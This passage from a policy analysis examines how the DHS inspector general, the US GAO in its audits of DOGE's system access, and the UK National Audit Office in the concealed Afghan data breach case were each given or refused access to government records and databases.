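The other two entries are the Enforcement Integrated Database and the Unified Immigration Portal, which the office used, or wanted to use, partly for open-ended analysis. Percival's concern is most justified for these two. He exaggerated when he referred to "all" the department's systems, but the office did want continuing access to up-to-date data in several of them. But ICE had allowed such access for ten years, and the dispute over these two databases was not obviously about classified information.

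The law is less clear than Cuffari suggested on whether the right to records includes a right to database accounts. The department could have argued that extracts were enough, though Cuffari's office said it could not validate the ones it received for Secure Flight. Cuffari had no clear way to sue, so he could not easily get a ruling on the question.

### The secretary's power to stop an audit

Section 417 of title 5 of the U.S. Code lets the Homeland Security secretary restrict the inspector general's audits and investigations that involve national security, intelligence, counterterrorism or similarly sensitive matters. The secretary can limit access to the information or end the project to prevent disclosure of sensitive information, preserve national security or prevent "a significant impairment to the interests of the United States".

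The secretary must give the inspector general written reasons. The inspector general then informs the president and Congress and states whether he or she agrees. The deadline for telling Congress is 30 days, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026).

In a letter to Noem, Duckworth (2026) wrote that no secretary had used the power since the department was created more than two decades earlier. Cuffari said he had never received a notice under section 417. But Percival had reminded the inspector general's office of the power more than once, and had asked for a list of every open audit, inspection and investigation, including criminal ones. Percival said that neither he nor Noem had tried to stop any investigation, and that she needed the list to judge whether using the power might ever be appropriate.

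Percival's reasoning has some logic, since a secretary can't stop a project she does not know about. But a full list could also reveal to the department's leaders that they or their colleagues were under criminal investigation. Section 417 covers only sensitive matters, so it does not explain a request for every routine audit.

Duckworth considered the reminders an implied threat. She suspected they explained why the office had been slow to investigate shootings by immigration officers, though she gave no direct evidence of this in her letter. On the day she wrote the letter, the office announced eight reviews of immigration enforcement and related matters, including how ICE investigates allegations of excessive force.

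The extent of the secretary's power under section 417 is also disputed. Duckworth called it a broad authority with many possible pretexts. Greenblatt, in *Statement on DHS Inspector General Threats*, described it as highly limited. The section restricts the range of subjects, but a determined secretary could probably interpret "the interests of the United States" broadly. The duty to explain the decision to Congress may constrain the secretary more than the wording does.

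If Noem had invoked the power, Congress would have received her reasons, Cuffari's response and the name of the person responsible. By asking for more justification instead, the department could keep the auditors out for months without providing any of these. Its legal position was also weaker than the Justice Department's in 2015, when the Office of Legal Counsel identified three secrecy laws that restricted that department's inspector general. According to Cuffari, Percival cited no law that expressly limited the Homeland Security inspector general's access.

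If Noem had used section 417, Congress would have known which of Cuffari's projects she had stopped. Cuffari would not necessarily have been better off, because she could have ended the projects completely.

### The security tests at CBP and TSA

During the same period, CBP let the inspector general's office try to break into its network as an intruder would. These penetration tests were part of an audit that ran from October 2024 to December 2025. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* that the auditors also gathered data and documents, observed processes, interviewed officials and carried out technical assessments.

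They found that all of CBP's network users, more than 76,000 people, had access to a highly privileged service account. Any of them could use it to change passwords, access permissions and security settings, or to take over accounts with access to sensitive data. CBP also failed to remove access properly when people left or changed jobs, and had trouble identifying which accounts were privileged.

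In response to the audit, CBP revoked the excessive privileges the auditors had identified and ran a scan, which found no other misconfiguration of the same kind. It sent the auditors evidence in April and July 2026. They closed one of their recommendations but still wanted documents showing that CBP had analysed more than 100 possible attack paths.

A similar audit of TSA, the office's fifth of access controls in the department, appeared at the end of September 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds* that TSA had not secured its privileged accounts or reviewed access every year, and did not consistently disable departing employees' accounts. Wilkinson does not mention penetration tests at TSA, so CBP is the clearer example of hands-on access.

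CBP was therefore able to arrange technical access for auditors, including access that would have let a careless auditor do serious damage. In the same months, it refused to let the same office read BorderStat and TECS. Technical obstacles or distrust of the auditors' competence are thus unlikely to explain the refusals.

A penetration test is only a partial precedent. It normally has an agreed target and an end date, like the scope the department wanted Cuffari to define. It shows whether an intruder could reach the data, but not whether the data are accurate or complete. An auditor could test every password on Secure Flight without learning whether TSA had checked a particular passenger.

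The CBP findings give auditors less reason to rely on the agency's data. Because thousands of people could take over other accounts, a log of which account changed an entry does not reliably show who changed it. These weak controls gave the auditors good reason to check more of CBP's records directly, which required better access.

### Objections to direct access

Privacy is probably the best argument for extracts. A general account on Homeland Security's databases exposes information about huge numbers of people, most of whom have nothing to do with any particular audit. An extract can leave those people out, or remove names and addresses that the auditor does not need.

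Extracts create their own privacy risk, however, because each one is another copy of the data to store and protect. An account lets the auditor examine the records in place. The department could make the account read-only, hide unnecessary fields and log every query. Someone outside the audited agency's management would have to review those logs, because managers could use them to see where the audit was heading.

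Direct access also gives attackers more accounts to target. A few read-only accounts for auditors would add little to a network with 76,000 users, but CBP's failures show why the department should take the risk seriously. While the misconfiguration existed, anyone who stole an ordinary user's login could have reached the privileged account. Auditors' accounts would need an expiry date and the same protections as everyone else's.

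Auditors' queries could also disrupt operations, since a badly designed query can slow a live system and delay passengers at the gate. Auditors can run large queries at quiet times, or on a continuously updated copy of the database if they can check it against the original. This concern is weaker for BorderStat because data warehouses are designed to let people analyse data without disturbing operational systems.

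The department's experience with the Enforcement Integrated Database is useful evidence on all three points. If ten years of access had led to leaks, security breaches or slow systems, Noem and her officials would have had an obvious reason to mention it. Their statements, as reported by The Hill, include no such example.

Executive control is a harder issue because a secretary is responsible for undercover operations and intelligence sources, which an auditor's mistake could put at risk. Some limits on access are therefore justified. Section 417 already allows them, but a secretary who uses it must explain the limits.

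Tight control of information can also prevent an agency from fixing its own problems. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that a key finding from covert tests of TSA's security was classified Top Secret. The department restricted it to 13 people: seven in the department, three members of Congress, two in the inspector general's office and one in the president's executive office. Nobody could share it further without Noem's written permission. According to CBS News, TSA itself could not see the report, and the recommendations remained unresolved.

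### Under a new secretary

Markwayne Mullin, a senator from Oklahoma, replaced Noem in late March 2026. At Mullin's confirmation hearing, Peters called for a secretary who would "protect and cooperate with independent oversight" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Nomination of Hon. Markwayne Mullin*, 2026). Zimmermann, a Washington Examiner journalist, reported that Mullin promised to do "everything that's required of me by law" in an inspector general's investigation of Corey Lewandowski, one of Noem's top aides. This commitment was limited because the department already maintained that it was following the law.

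The Senate homeland security committee told Percival it was investigating Cuffari's allegations. Welch and Blumenthal (2026) asked Cuffari whether the lack of cooperation was affecting any inquiry into Noem's approval of no-bid advertising contracts. Senator Mark Warner urged Mullin to stop any interference with oversight, according to his office's *Warner Demands DHS Accountability*.

By April, the inspector general's office had also paused about 85% of its audits and reviews, including work on detention centres and use of force, because of a partial government shutdown. Criminal investigators kept working without pay. Cuffari had already told Congress that there were more access problems than the 11 in his table, and that his office would resume talks with the department about them once funding returned.

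The office was opening new reviews again by the summer. In June, it announced one on deaths in ICE detention and another on the use of force in ICE facilities. On July 1, it began to examine whether the department had broken rules when it reassigned senior staff under Noem (Federal News Network, *DHS IG investigating reassignments of senior staff under Noem*). In August, the office said a Noem-era policy had hampered its inquiry into FEMA employees who had skipped homes with Trump signs (Newhouse, 2026, *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes*).

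These reviews show that the office could work under Mullin, but not that it had regained its database accounts. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline of the dispute, whose last entry is from June 2026, records no restoration of access, though the department could have restored some accounts without announcing it.

A change of secretary may not settle the dispute, because similar complaints predate Noem. In a letter to Congress, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) reported that the Secret Service had erased text messages from January 5 and 6, 2021, after the office asked for electronic communications. The Secret Service erased them as part of a programme to replace devices. Grassley and Loudermilk (2024) raised allegations of restricted access with the Biden administration's homeland security secretary. Cuffari's office made its BorderStat request ten days before that administration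 ended.

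## GAO's right of access and its audits of DOGE

Unlike an inspector general, the head of GAO can sue a federal agency that withholds records. Section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, which grants this power, requires several steps before a lawsuit, and the president or the budget director can sometimes block the suit. GAO's audits of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in 2025 and 2026 show how effective the right is when many agencies resist at once.

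### From a request to a lawsuit

Section 716 requires each agency to give the Comptroller General the information he or she needs about its duties, powers, activities, organisation and finances. GAO may also inspect the agency's records to get that information. Normally auditors ask for documents and meetings, and the agency provides them. If a record does not arrive "within a reasonable time", the Comptroller General can begin a formal procedure:

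1. The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, stating the legal authority for the inspection and the reason for it.
2. The agency head has 20 days to respond. The response must describe the record and explain why the agency is withholding it.
3. If GAO has not been able to inspect the record by then, the Comptroller General may report the refusal to the president, the budget director, the attorney general, the agency head and Congress.
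4. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue the agency head in the federal district court in Washington. The court can order the agency head to produce the record and can punish disobedience as contempt.

If an agency head received the letter on March 1, GAO could report to Congress on March 22 and sue on April 12. Six weeks is short compared with the FBI dispute, which lasted years, but GAO may spend many months on informal requests before it sends the letter.

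During the second 20-day wait, the president or the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, can block the lawsuit by certifying to GAO and Congress that the record meets two conditions. First, the government could withhold the record from the public under the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for privileged internal documents or law enforcement records. Second, disclosure is reasonably likely "to impair substantially the operations of the Government". The president or director must explain the reasons in full and cannot delegate the decision. GAO also cannot sue for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO.

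Much of the information GAO wanted about DOGE would fit these exemptions poorly. For example, a list of who can edit a contracts database is not legal advice or policy deliberation, and is rarely a law enforcement record. But section 716 does not provide for a judge to review a certification, so even a weak one might hold up a case.

The power to sue also covers less than the right to information. An agency must give GAO "information", but the lawsuit is for an order "to produce a record". If officials refuse to meet the auditors or show them how a system works, it is unclear what the Comptroller General could ask the court to order. This seriously limits audits of computer systems, where auditors learn a lot by watching someone use the system. Like the Inspector General Act, section 716 does not specify whether auditors can have their own database accounts. The right to "inspect" a record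 suggests more than the right to receive a copy, but an agency could argue that showing auditors a screen is enough.

### Walker v. Cheney and the 2017 Act

The Comptroller General gained the power to sue in 1980 and first used it against a federal official in 2002. The case concerned a group that President George W. Bush had set up under Vice President Dick Cheney to develop a national energy policy. Two House Democrats, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, had asked GAO to find out whom the group had consulted. Each was the ranking member, or most senior minority-party member, of his committee.

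Comptroller General David Walker requested the names of the people the group had met, the dates and subjects of the meetings, and the group's costs. Cheney's office provided some cost records but refused the rest. Cheney argued that GAO had no authority to demand the information and that doing so interfered unconstitutionally with the executive branch. Walker sent the formal letter in July 2001, reported the refusal in August and sued in February 2002. Neither Bush nor his budget director issued a certification.

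In December 2002, Judge John Bates dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. He ruled that Walker lacked standing because the Constitution requires anyone who sues in federal court to have suffered a concrete injury. Walker had lost nothing personally, since he wanted the information for Congress. Any injury to Congress was too vague. Congress as a whole had not tried to get the documents, and no committee had subpoenaed them. The statute allowed the Comptroller General to sue, but Bates did not consider that general permission enough.

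Walker chose not to appeal. The ruling did not bind other judges, but it gave agencies' lawyers a reason to doubt that GAO could carry out its threat.

Congress responded 14 years later with the GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017. The Act authorises the Comptroller General to obtain the agency records he or she requires, "including through the bringing of civil actions". It also requires courts to recognise "the continuing force and effect" of this authorisation until Congress repeals it. A judge can therefore no longer easily reason that Congress has not approved such lawsuits, or that one Congress's approval does not carry over to a later Congress.

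The Act also settled a dispute about the National Directory of New Hires, which the Department of Health and Human Services had refused to open to GAO. The directory holds employment and wage records from across the country, so auditors can use it to check whether people who claim benefits have undeclared jobs.

The 2017 Act may not fully solve the standing problem, because standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot remove by statute. GAO's best argument would be that an officer with a legal right to information is injured when an agency withholds it, as a member of the public is when an agency wrongly rejects a freedom of information request. The agency could reply that the Comptroller General still wants the information only on behalf of Congress. A Comptroller General who sued today would have a stronger case than Walker did. But after a second defeat, every agency would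 know it could ignore GAO's letters, so there is some sense in keeping a lawsuit as a threat rather than filing one.

### DOGE's access to agency systems

President Trump created DOGE by executive order on January 20, 2025, with a central staff in the Executive Office of the President and teams at individual agencies. Elon Musk, its public face, left the government that spring. The order required agency heads to give the central staff "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" and to software and IT systems, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026). Members of Congress soon asked GAO to find out which systems DOGE's teams could use and whether they were protecting the data. By the end of April 2025, Comptroller General Gene Dodaro had told senators about audits at the Treasury, the Social Security Administration and the Office of Personnel Management, according to FedScoop's *GAO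 audits of DOGE’s ‘digital footprint’ in IT systems underway* (2025).

The executive order was more explicit about systems than section 716 is. It was also easier to enforce, because the president can dismiss most agency heads. GAO is part of the legislative branch, so it has to persuade officials, complain to Congress or go to court.

The Treasury appointed a DOGE employee on January 21, 2025, and he had direct access to three federal payment systems before he left on February 6. GAO began auditing that access in March and published its findings 13 months later. The Treasury let GAO look at the systems, but at several other agencies, GAO spent 18 months requesting documents about DOGE's accounts and never received all of them.

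DOGE's experience shows that agencies can quickly give newcomers access to sensitive systems. It also supports some of the caution about direct access, because the same Treasury employee broke the security rules.

DOGE also tried to place a team at GAO. Government Executive reported in May 2025 that GAO refused on the grounds that executive orders do not apply to a legislative branch agency.

### The Treasury report

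The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service processes payments for most federal agencies. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (April 2026) covers DOGE's access to the bureau's payment systems between January 20 and April 11, 2025. The report shows what GAO could do when an agency let it see the systems.

The auditors compared service tickets, which showed what access the bureau had approved, with the systems themselves and with logs of what the DOGE accounts had done. They observed the systems directly, including the accounts, each account's roles and each role's privileges. They interviewed officials, including database administrators, to clear up inconsistencies.

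Each type of evidence can mislead without the others. A ticket shows what someone meant to allow, which may differ from what the system allowed, and a list of privileges shows what a person could do but not whether he did it. At the Treasury, the employee could view, copy and print data in all three systems. For a short time he could also create, change and delete data in one of them, because the bureau had mistakenly given him those privileges. GAO found no evidence that he had changed anything. Government Executive reported that GAO blamed the mistake partly on lax procedures and repeated changes to the access request before the bureau approved it.

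GAO also assessed 14 security controls and found that the bureau had implemented only five. The bureau had not set up its security tools to detect and block unencrypted payment information, and the DOGE employee sent some of this information to colleagues at another agency without approval. The bureau agreed with three of GAO's six recommendations and took no position on the others. By September 2026, it had not implemented them.

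Even here, GAO depended on the agency for some of the analysis, such as the forensic examination of the employee's laptop, which the bureau carried out. Observing a system also gives auditors less access than having an account on it, because an official normally controls the screen, though the auditors could at least ask to see the next screen.

The findings also matter for audits of other agencies, because the bureau's payment records are an obvious independent source for testing whether those agencies' records are complete. Such a test would be much weaker if someone could delete payments from the bureau's records as well.

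### The labor board report

On the same day, GAO published *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a report about the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes over unfair labour practices. According to the report, two DOGE staff requested access to seven personnel systems. Officials said the board had approved two of the requests and created accounts, but the two staff never collected their laptops or activated the accounts.

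The auditors checked this against the sign-in logs for the two people's main network accounts and found no sign-ins between April 16 and July 25, 2025. This is fairly strong evidence, because the logs could have shown that the officials were wrong, but it covers only those accounts and dates. A member of the board's IT staff had alleged that DOGE members entered the board's case management systems in March. GAO did not examine that period, to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general, so its report provides no evidence for or against the allegation.

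GAO also could not verify how much access the board had given the two people. According to documents, one of them could create accounts, configure other employees' access and purge documents, but officials said the accounts no longer existed after August 2025, four months into the audit. Deleting unused accounts is good security practice, but it destroys evidence unless someone first records what each account could do.

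### The personnel report

GAO also tried to establish who had worked for DOGE. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published in August, identifies 206 people who held positions in the Executive Office of the President between January 20, 2025 and January 31, 2026. At least 128 of them had left those positions by the end of that period.

The auditors compiled the list from court filings, officials' public statements and information the agencies sent. They asked 25 agencies for information. Nine supplied documents, six replied that they had nobody who fitted the description, and ten had not provided the information by July 23, 2026. The Executive Office answered some questions but did not provide financial disclosures or respond to interview requests. Its officials told GAO that DOGE staff received the same ethics training as everyone else, but the White House would not provide training records to support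 this, as NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* also noted.

The nine agencies that supplied documents accounted for 64 people. Of these, 49 had completed ethics training, 18 had completed records management training, and 38 had filed financial disclosures. The others may still have followed the rules, because people on loan from another agency should generally do these things at their home agency. GAO could not check this if the home agency was one of the ten that had not answered.

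GAO tried to verify its results by sending them to the Executive Office for corrections. It also asked the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps employment data from across the government, for records of the jobs these people had held at other agencies. Those records could have filled some of the gaps the ten agencies left. Neither office had responded by July, so 206 is best read as a minimum.

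### The audit of six agencies

The broadest audit of DOGE's access to systems appeared on September 29, 2026, and covered six agencies. Four of them reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, which the agencies used for contracts, grants, personnel and finance. The online summary of GAO's *DOGE* and an article by Bracken (2026), *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, describe what each agency supplied:

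| Agency | Information about access | Information about security controls |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Various levels of access to eight systems | Six team members had a privacy briefing and four completed security training; no evidence for the rest |
| Department of Education | Two of six team members had access; no details of the level | Signed security rules for five of the six |
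| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Partial | A background check under way for one member; a 2017 check for another, without the result |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial | No response |
| Small Business Administration | No response | No response |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | No response | No response |

The systems contained sensitive personal information, but GAO could not determine whether DOGE's teams could view it or change it. The number of systems does not show what kind of access the teams had, and a person who can alter payments to contractors poses a very different risk from one who can only read a list of contracts.

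GAO concluded that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the agencies had protected their data. This is much weaker than a finding that the agencies had failed to protect it, because an agency that didn't answer would get the same result whatever its controls. Such an agency may still have had something to report. For example, the secretary of veterans affairs had said in February 2025 that DOGE representatives were reviewing the department's contracts.

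### The health department's screenshots

The Department of Health and Human Services was more cooperative. Daily Herald's *Agencies won't hand over records for an investigation*, which draws on emails reviewed by The Washington Post, reports that the department had supplied much of the documentation by spring 2026. But it withheld screenshots and a routine walk-through, in which officials show auditors how a system works. GAO needed both to corroborate details of DOGE's access.

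The department worried that the information it gave GAO might differ from what it had produced in lawsuits. A GAO lawyer offered several ways to deal with this. Nearly two hours later, a department lawyer replied that the department's position had not changed and that it wanted to "close out the engagement".

Government lawyers can reasonably want to keep informal remarks out of a case, because the other side could quote an official who misspeaks in a meeting. But this is a weak reason to withhold a screenshot, which shows only what is in the system. If the screenshot contradicted the department's court filings, the court would probably also want to know about the contradiction.

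Screenshots are limited evidence because the department would choose which screens to capture, and a screenshot taken in 2026 might show only current permissions, not those of early 2025. The walk-through would have been more useful because auditors could have asked about earlier permissions and requested the logs. But it is harder to get through a court than screenshots are, since it is a meeting rather than a record.

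A department spokeswoman said the department had been responsive since the previous summer, providing several sets of documents, detailed written answers and calls with GAO staff. That may well be true, but without the screenshots or the walk-through, GAO had to rely heavily on the department's own description of events.

### The agencies' reasons and GAO's replies

NOAA's general counsel told GAO that it lacked the authority to audit at a ranking member's request. Ranking members of several committees and five other Democrats had requested the September audit. Two of the six agencies, including NOAA, challenged GAO's authority, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

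This argument has a small basis in the law. Section 717 of title 31, which covers GAO's evaluations, refers to requests from committees, and one member is not a committee. But the same section lets the Comptroller General begin an evaluation on his or her own initiative. GAO can therefore adopt a ranking member's question as its own, and section 716 does not make access depend on who asked. According to Bracken, GAO replied that it had "ample statutory authority" both to do the work and to obtain the information.

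NOAA's position would also have kept the minority party in Congress from using GAO to examine an administration whose party controlled the committees. Agencies will find the argument less useful from January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress.

The CFPB, the SEC and the Department of Education cited pending litigation or the nature of the information as reasons to limit GAO's access. GAO replied that neither reason reduces its right of access, because it must keep records as confidential as the agency head must, and that it had obtained similar material from these and other agencies in earlier cybersecurity audits. The reply is persuasive because section 716 has no exception for litigation. Controversial programmes also attract lawsuits, so an exception would prevent GAO from examining many of the programmes that Congress most wants it to examine.

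The CFPB also complained of an "undue burden" and accused GAO of misunderstanding how the executive branch manages its staff. The burden may have been real, since the administration was firing many of the bureau's employees, but some of the missing evidence was simple, such as proof that a few people had completed a security course. Section 716 has no general exception for burdensome requests, although GAO can narrow them.

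### How common the refusals are

Agencies also resisted GAO on subjects other than DOGE. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) reports that at a staff meeting in May 2026, GAO's leaders spoke of "significant access issues" and named OMB, the Small Business Administration and the departments of Housing, Commerce and Education as particularly uncooperative. GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told staff that agencies had denied some requests outright. Agencies had also withheld data that they used to provide without difficulty.

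She was more positive in an interview with NOTUS, saying "for most of our work, we're getting what we need". Because GAO covers the whole federal government, a few hostile agencies could seriously hamper some audits without affecting most others. However, she said GAO does not track how many audits run into access problems, so her statement is hard to test.

Agencies delayed GAO's work under President Biden too. In 2024, GAO complained that the Department of Education "regularly delayed providing information", and members of Congress had to intervene. The auditors eventually found errors that led 432,000 fewer people to submit the main application for student aid. In another audit, which began in July 2024, GAO approached 12 generals, admirals and civilian defence leaders about a senator's block on military promotions, and none would speak to it. The resistance in 2025 and 2026 was different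 because agencies disputed GAO's authority and refused records they had previously supplied.

When an agency refuses to help, GAO can sometimes rely on public sources. The CFPB declined to meet the auditors about its reorganisation, citing litigation, according to regreport.info's *GAO stands by report on reorg status of CFPB* (2026). GAO wrote its report mainly from court filings, official notices and press releases. NOTUS compared GAO's access to that of an average person with a computer, which is slightly unfair because GAO also had some non-public documents about staff on loan to the bureau. For another report, on the savings DOGE claimed, GAO used public databases such as USASpending.gov alongside DOGE's published figures.

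Public sources are most useful when an agency has published a claim that auditors can test, as DOGE did with its savings. They are little help in finding out what someone could do with an account in a private system.

GAO's leaders advised staff to consider narrowing their requests to reluctant agencies, and to track missed deadlines so that supervisors or members of Congress could step in. This approach is sensible but works less well when the majority in Congress does not want to confront the president. The Comptroller General is then left to decide whether to sue.

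### Choosing the next Comptroller General

GAO has had no confirmed head since Dodaro's 15-year term ended in December 2025. On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, to the post. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, called the situation unprecedented because OMB has clashed with GAO since Trump's first term, particularly over whether the president can withhold money that Congress has approved.

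The nomination creates a conflict in the access procedure. OMB's director, Russell Vought, is one of the two people who can block a GAO lawsuit by certification, and he has said that GAO "shouldn't exist". If the Senate confirms Ueland, Vought's former deputy will decide whether to bring those lawsuits during a 15-year term.

Ueland told senators that he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey". He knows Congress well from his many years as a senior Republican aide in the Senate. But a Comptroller General can weaken the right of access by not using it, and people outside GAO might not notice if he chose not to send a letter.

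Critics objected to the selection process as well as to the candidate. According to Peters, the congressional commission that should have recommended at least three candidates never met to discuss any. Dodaro and Walker, the plaintiff in *Walker v. Cheney*, wrote in Fortune that every appointment since 1980 had followed the procedure. A group of 540 former GAO employees warned that a party that considers GAO's leadership partisan can easily dismiss even strong evidence. Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, defended the process and argued that waste and fraud had grown under the previous Comptroller General because Congress ignored GAO's recommendations.

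The committee approved Ueland 8 to 7 along party lines on December 1 (Bracken, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, 2026). Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, then kept the nomination out of a group vote on many of Trump's nominees (Heckman, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, 2026). Tillis said he objected to the way the White House had bypassed Congress, not to Ueland himself (Political Wire, *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee*, 2026). On December 4, he was still refusing to let the Senate speed up the confirmation (Raw Story, *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush*, 2026).

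Republican leaders could still hold a separate vote on Ueland before the session ends. If they do not, the nomination will return to the president, who could resubmit it to a Democratic-controlled Senate or ask the commission for names.

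## The UK National Audit Office and the concealed Afghan data breach

By 2024, the UK's Ministry of Defence had leaked the personal details of thousands of Afghans and was running a secret scheme to bring some of them to Britain. It did not tell the Comptroller and Auditor General, Gareth Davies, about either until a court lifted the secrecy in July 2025. Davies therefore could not have listed in 2024 what the ministry was withholding, as auditors could in the American disputes, where Joseph Cuffari could list 11 refusals and GAO could name the agencies that had not answered.

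### The two rights of access

Davies has a separate right of access for each of his two main types of audit. For value-for-money examinations, section 8 of the National Audit Act 1983 gives him access "at all reasonable times" to the documents he "may reasonably require". For the audit of a department's accounts, section 8 of the Government Resources and Accounts Act 2000 gives him access to any document relating to those accounts.

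Neither section defines "documents". The word presumably covers electronic files, but the sections, like the American statutes, do not specify whether auditors can have their own accounts on a live system.

The "reasonably require" test applies only to value-for-money work. It ties each request to a particular examination, so a department could use it to resist a demand for everything on a server. Under the 2000 Act, a document only has to relate to the accounts, and most contracts and payments do.

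Under the 1983 Act, the document must also be "in the custody or under the control of" the body being audited. A department has custody of what it holds and arguably controls what it can order someone else to hand over, but the limits are unclear. In 2021, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the NAO could see private emails that ministers and officials used for government business. In a reply recorded in Parallel Parliament's *National Audit Office* (2021), the Treasury minister Lord Agnew repeated the statutory wording and cited guidance on making such emails accessible, for example by copying them to a government address. He did not say whether an email that stayed in a private account was under the department's control.

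The same phrase determines which contractor records the right covers. For example, the Ministry of Defence hired Mears to find rental homes for resettled Afghans. If the contract lets the ministry demand Mears's rent records, those records are arguably under the ministry's control, but Mears's private calculations of its profit margin probably are not. The 2000 Act goes further, covering contractors that compile or handle a department's financial records, such as a payroll firm, and relevant documents that any government department holds, not just the one whose accounts are under audit.

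Both Acts also oblige people to explain documents. Under the 1983 Act, Davies can require "information and explanation", as far as is reasonably necessary, from anyone who holds a document or is accountable for it. The 2000 Act adds a duty to assist him. He can therefore make an official who hands over a spreadsheet explain its columns, whereas GAO can sue only for the record itself. But the duty to explain in both Acts concerns particular documents, so it is of little use until the auditors have identified one.

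Neither section sets a deadline or provides for a lawsuit. Davies's main sanction is the opinion he gives Parliament on the accounts, and he used it against the same ministry in November 2025. According to the NAO's *Ministry of Defence accounts 2024-25*, the ministry could not support a £6.13 billion figure for unfinished building projects and other assets, many of them connected with nuclear weapons. Davies described its decision not to provide all the evidence as a limitation "imposed by management" and qualified his opinion. The sanction worked here because the £6.13 billion appeared in the accounts, so the auditors knew to ask about it.

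The 1983 Act also bars the Comptroller and Auditor General from questioning "the merits of the policy objectives" of a department. He could examine whether the ministry overpaid for Afghan families' hotel rooms, but not whether Britain should have invited the families. It is less clear whether he could ask if the danger they faced justified a scheme of that size.

### The leak and the secret scheme

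On February 22, 2022, a defence official emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside the government. The official wanted help checking about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to the UK, according to the government's account in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*. But the official had not noticed that the spreadsheet contained hidden data. The file had 33,345 lines, with details of about 18,700 applicants and some of their relatives.

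The NAO's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) sets out what happened next. The ministry discovered the leak on August 14, 2023, when someone posted the details of ten people on Facebook. Within days, it told the police and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection. It then asked the High Court for an injunction to keep the leak out of the news. On September 1, the court went further than the ministry's original request and granted a super-injunction, which also barred people from revealing that the injunction existed. The judge accepted the ministry's assessment that the Taliban would probably obtain the data if the leak became widely known, endangering the applicants and their families.

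That autumn, the government began planning the Afghanistan Response Route, a relocation scheme for people at high risk because of the leak who did not qualify under existing schemes. A cabinet committee first asked for plans to move about 150 people and their immediate families. In March 2024, it agreed to add about 2,300 people and 11,500 relatives, and the first invitations went out in April.

In January 2025, the ministry commissioned an independent review from Paul Rimmer. He concluded in June that appearing in the file was unlikely on its own to make someone a target, and called the scheme an "extremely significant intervention" to address a potentially limited extra risk. Davies might not have been able to make that judgement himself, because it comes close to questioning the policy. The ministry closed the scheme to new offers on July 4. On July 15, the High Court lifted the super-injunction,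 and the defence secretary, John Healey, told the House of Commons about the leak and the scheme.

### What the auditors were told

According to the Public Accounts Committee's press release, republished by WiredGov, the ministry told a single NAO audit director that there was a secret matter. It did not tell the director the consequences, the number of people involved or the cost, and it forbade the director to pass the information on.

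This was of almost no use for an audit. The statutory powers belong to the Comptroller and Auditor General personally, and the director could not tell him. The director would also have found it hard to ask for documents on his behalf, because the director did not know what they concerned and could not explain the request to colleagues.

Some journalists knew about the leak long before the country's chief public auditor did. They had contacted the ministry about it in August 2023, and The Independent and other media organisations spent nearly two years trying to scrutinise the ministry's actions in secret court hearings, but they could not publish what they knew.

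### The £850 million estimate

The NAO began its fieldwork in July 2025 and published its report on September 3. The ministry had estimated that the scheme would cost the government about £850 million, with £400 million already spent and £450 million to come. The estimate excluded at least £2.5 million in legal costs and any compensation for people whose data the ministry had leaked. When the auditors asked for supporting documents, the ministry did not provide enough evidence to give them confidence that the estimate was complete and accurate.

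The published figures also do not obviously fit together. The ministry estimated that 7,355 people would come through the scheme, at a cost to the government of £128,000 each. That comes to £941 million, about £90 million more than the ministry's total. There may be a simple explanation, such as an earlier headcount, but the gap shows why the auditors wanted to see the ministry's calculations.

The matter could not be settled from the accounts because the ministry had included the scheme's costs in its total spending on Afghan resettlement instead of recording them separately. The ministry told the NAO that it did this to comply with the super-injunction. It later acknowledged that it could have separated the costs, according to Beyond the Vote's *54th Report* (2025), a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's findings.

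This concealment is harder to detect than the deletion of 20 payments in the earlier example, because nobody had to remove anything. If the auditors had compared the ministry's ledger with its bank's list of payments, the two could have matched exactly. If they had traced a hotel bill to its invoice, they could have found a real hotel housing real Afghan families. But the ledger had no label showing which scheme had brought them. The ministry's spending on Afghan resettlement did rise from £31 million in 2022-23 to £337 million in 2024-25, but an official could have attributed the increase to the larger, publicly known scheme, which probably did explain much of it.

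The NAO later explained how the ministry had calculated the £128,000 figure in its *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes* (2026). The ministry had divided costs from 2023-24 onwards by the number of people it expected to relocate from 2025-26 onwards. It therefore included two years of costs but not the people who arrived in those years, which would tend to make the average too high. The figure may still be roughly right, because the government expects all its Afghan schemes since 2021 to cost £5.7 billion and to resettle about 47,000 people, or about £120,000 per person.

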